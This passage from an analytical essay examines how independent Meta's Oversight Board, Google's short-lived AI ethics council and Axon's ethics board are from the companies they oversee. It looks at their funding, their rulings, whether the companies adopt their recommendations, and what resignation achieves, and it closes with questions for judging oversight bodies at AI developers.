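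In this model, an unwilling body never blocks, so a single block proves that the body is willing to rule against a developer. In reality, an unwilling body could block a minor product to look independent, so a block should count as stronger evidence when the developer loses more from it.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board reviews the company's decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram. It deals mostly with speech, but as with the AI bodies, a very rich company created it and pays for it. It has also published far more of its record than OpenAI's committee.

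Meta has taken steps to protect the Oversight Board's independence. It chose the first co-chairs, who then picked the other original members with Meta. Members can serve up to three three-year terms, and the trustees who formally appoint them can't remove them over their rulings. Meta put $130 million into a trust for the Board in 2019 and another $150 million in 2022. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* explains that the trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take the money back when it dislikes a decision.

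In *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, the Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek (2024) describes a Board with fairly robust independence but an extremely limited jurisdiction. The Board's charter makes its rulings on individual posts binding on Meta but names no way to enforce them. Meta must reply to the Board's policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. When Douek wrote, the Board couldn't review decisions about accounts, advertising, groups, the platforms' features or which posts their algorithms promote. She compares this to authoritarian governments that let their courts be independent but keep them away from anything the government cares about.

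Within its limits, the Board readily overrules Meta. It received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, according to the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). In 31 of those cases, which it calls summary decisions, Meta had already reversed itself after the Board asked about the post. Meta therefore admitted error in at least 48 percent of that year's cases. A more recent ruling, the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views*, overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake video containing hate speech against refugees. The Board reports that Meta has kept its promise to honor these rulings.

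A high share of reversals is weaker evidence of courage than it looks, because the Board chooses its own cases. It took about one appeal in every 8,600 in 2024, so it could choose mostly clear mistakes that Meta was happy to correct. Restoring or removing one post also has almost no effect on Meta. The charter calls for Meta to apply each ruling to identical posts in similar contexts where feasible, but Douek found that neither Meta nor the Board had publicly tracked how widely Meta did so.

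### Whether Meta follows the advice

The Board's recommendations could change how Meta treats billions of users, so what happens to them matters more than what happens to any single post. The five-year report claims that Meta has implemented 75 percent of more than 300 recommendations. The annual report puts the figure at 74 percent, but includes recommendations still in progress and those that Meta says cover work it already does. The annual report's detailed count, from August 2025, is less favorable.

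| Status | Recommendations | Share (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|
| Published information shows full implementation | 60 | 19% |
| Published information shows partial implementation | 47 | 15% |
| Meta reports progress | 89 | 28% |
| Meta says it has done or already does this, without published proof | 47 | 15% |
| Meta declined | 46 | 15% |
| Meta omitted or reframed the recommendation | 26 | 8% |

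These categories add up to 315, two fewer than the Board's total. By the strictest measure, Meta has adopted fewer than one in five recommendations, but that measure may be too strict because a company can make a real change without publishing proof. In *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* (Turner, 2026), Meta counts 326 recommendations it has responded to, though a response can be a refusal.

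Meta's handling of elections shows that a recommendation can be called "implemented" without public evidence that it worked. In 2023 the Oversight Board asked for a framework to measure how well Meta protects elections, including public figures. Meta reported in June 2025 that it had built one, and the Board welcomed this but acknowledged that it hadn't seen the framework in use. In October 2026 the Board complained that Meta still had no public measures of whether its enforcement during elections worked (Oversight Board, 2026).

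Some recommendations did change a system that mattered to powerful people. Meta's cross-check program gave prominent users' posts extra review before removing them, and harmful posts could stay up for weeks or months during those reviews. After a whistleblower exposed the program, the Board made 32 recommendations. Meta admitted to "a lack of governance" and later reported a 96 percent drop in the time needed to resolve 90 percent of the cases in its review queues. The figure is Meta's own, but the episode is good evidence that the Board will criticize Meta's systems as well as its decisions on single posts.

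### The Trump ruling

Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely in January 2021, after his supporters attacked the US Capitol. It then asked the Board to review the decision. In May the Board upheld the suspension but objected to how the company had imposed it, and gave Facebook six months to decide again. Facebook chose a two-year suspension and restored the account in early 2023.

Douek calls the ruling politically deft but an abdication of duty. The Board looked tough without giving an answer that Facebook could defy. A defender could reply that Facebook's rules didn't provide for indefinite suspension, and that judges normally send a case back when an official has made up a penalty. That defense is reasonable for one ruling but becomes less convincing as the examples accumulate.

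In July 2022 Meta asked its Oversight Board whether it should keep removing false claims about COVID-19. Nine months later the Board told Meta to keep the policy but begin reassessing each of the 80 claims it was removing. When the Board considered Meta's ban on adult nudity, it told the company to define criteria that respected human rights. Douek thought the Board should have defined them itself. She suggests the Board avoids clear answers on divisive subjects because people could ignore or attack them.

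### Rulings that touch Meta's strategy

In January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced the end of professional fact-checking in the United States and looser rules on subjects such as immigration and gender identity. The Board publicly rebuked the company on 23 April, 106 days later. Paolo Carozza, a co-chair of the Board, said at the time that Meta was still sending it cases at the usual rate (Paul and Wang, 2025, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*). So Meta didn't retaliate at once, but it did go ahead with its plans.

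Meta replaced fact-checking with Community Notes, a system in which users add context to misleading posts and rate one another's notes. Meta asked the Board how to choose countries for an expansion abroad. Jahangir (2026), in *Oversight Board Flags Human Rights Risks in Meta's Global Community Notes Rollout*, reports that the Board warned of harm in repressive states, conflict zones and countries facing elections. The Board set out when Meta should exclude a country or delay a launch, but didn't tell Meta to halt the expansion.

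On 9 September 2026, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries, including Nicaragua and Venezuela. It hoped the notes would eventually let it end fact-checking there too, according to AFP's *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes*. AFP is one of the fact-checkers that would lose the work. The next day, the Oversight Board (2026) objected that some of these countries had the risks it had named. The Board credited Meta for testing before a full launch, but was still waiting for the first report it had requested on how Meta would choose countries.

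| Matter | Board's authority | What the Board did | What Meta did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single posts | Binding | Overruled Meta often | Complied, according to the Board |
| Trump's suspension, 2021 | Binding | Upheld it and returned the choice of penalty | Chose two years |
| New speech rules, 2025 | Advice | Rebuked Meta after 106 days | Went ahead |
| Community Notes abroad, 2026 | Advice | Listed conditions for delay or exclusion | Began tests in 16 countries |

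The Board rules less readily on strategy than on single posts, largely because its charter gives it no power to block a policy. But Meta had asked it directly about Trump, COVID-19 and Community Notes, and the Board could have given a plainer answer each time. Meta could easily have ignored a flat "no" to Community Notes, which would have hurt the Board by showing everyone how weak it was. A body in that position protects its standing by asking for procedures and reports, which a company can usually supply without changing course.

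### What happens when the money runs out

An irrevocable trust protects Meta's Oversight Board from punishment for its past rulings but doesn't oblige Meta to make the next payment. In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the Board's funding significantly and told members that funding might stop after 2028. Meta was also referring fewer cases to the Board.

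Eight weeks later Meta added $13 million to the trust, which secured the Board's work through 2028. The heise online article *Meta's Oversight Board receives another 13 million US dollars* called the payment a surprise. In 2024 Meta had promised at least $30 million a year, according to Reuters (2026), though an earlier Reuters report put the figure at $35 million. The new payment is less than half of either figure, but the trust may still have held money from earlier years.

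The Board would like to reduce its dependence on Meta by working for other companies, perhaps including AI developers. Quartz (2026) reported that this would require changes to the Board's legal documents. In April, GigaLaw's *Meta's Oversight Board Considering Changes Based on AI* relayed an Engadget report that Meta had so far declined to move forward with the plan. Meta therefore controls the Board's income and, in practice, its chance of finding other income, so few overseers could have higher client dependence.

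Platformer linked the funding cuts to Meta's spending on AI and its shift toward automated moderation. The Board's sharpest criticism had come a year before the cuts, and nobody has shown that Meta made them to punish the Board. But whatever Meta's motive, a member who wants the Board to exist in 2029 has a reason to be careful.

The Board has continued to criticize Meta since then. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reported that the Board raised due process concerns in June 2026 about how the company bans accounts. The Board's October statement criticized Meta for removing accounts of the "No Kings" protest movement before the American midterm elections and for restricting the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Published findings like these are the mildest kind of adverse ruling, but the Board made them when it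 had an obvious reason to keep quiet.

### What resignation can achieve

Members of an oversight body that can't block anything can still resign. On 26 March 2019, Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on AI ethics. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met.

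The council never had a chance to rule on a Google product, so its record can't show whether it would have ruled against one. The record does show that Google could abolish the council in an afternoon, and that Google's staff had more influence over it than it was ever likely to have over the company.

The ethics board at Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, is a better test because its members both won and lost arguments with the company. In 2019 they advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and Axon agreed not to. In the spring of 2022 they voted 8 to 4 against a small trial in which police would use drones armed with Tasers. Soon afterwards a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced a plan to develop Taser drones for schools, which went much further than the trial the board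 had rejected.

Within days, nine members resigned and Smith paused the project. The resignations weren't the only reason for the pause, because many other people were attacking the plan and Smith announced the pause just before the members published their statement. But the resignations probably made the plan harder to revive. Police departments buy from Axon with public money, and a department that wanted the drones would have had to explain why the company's own ethics advisers had quit.

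By resigning, the members also gave up their influence. Axon set up a new advisory council, and the old board could no longer object from inside the company. In December 2025, police in the Canadian city of Edmonton began testing Axon cameras that compare faces with a watch list. Until then, Axon had followed the board's advice on face recognition for six years, about half of that time after most of the members had left.

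Resignations can even help the company, because the members who object are the most likely to leave. If the eight opponents of the drone trial had resigned, the four remaining members would have approved it unanimously. A threat to resign may therefore be more effective than a resignation, if management believes it. The threat is strongest when several members make it together and customers or staff would care if they left.

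A designer can make resignation more powerful without giving the body any new formal veto. The company could agree in advance that departing members may publish their reasons, except for narrow categories of secret information. Its rules could also forbid any launch while the body lacks a quorum. If a launch needs the body's approval, a mass resignation would then stop it until the company found replacements, who would know why the seats were empty. The company could still choose friendlier people, so someone other than management should appoint the members.

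### What to ask for

A body that won't publish its reasoning can usually answer these requests without revealing how a model works:

- **The number of reviews**, and how many the body itself considered hard. Ask also how many models the developer withdrew or changed after learning that a review was coming.
- **The conditions imposed**, with the date on which the developer met each one and who checked.
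- **The rulings overridden**, including advice that management rejected and requests that it never answered.
- **The cost of the largest adverse ruling**, in days of delay or lost revenue. One expensive ruling is better evidence than 50 cheap ones.
- **What happened to the members afterwards.** Find out whether those who ruled against the developer kept their seats, their funding and their careers, and where the ones who ruled for it went to work.
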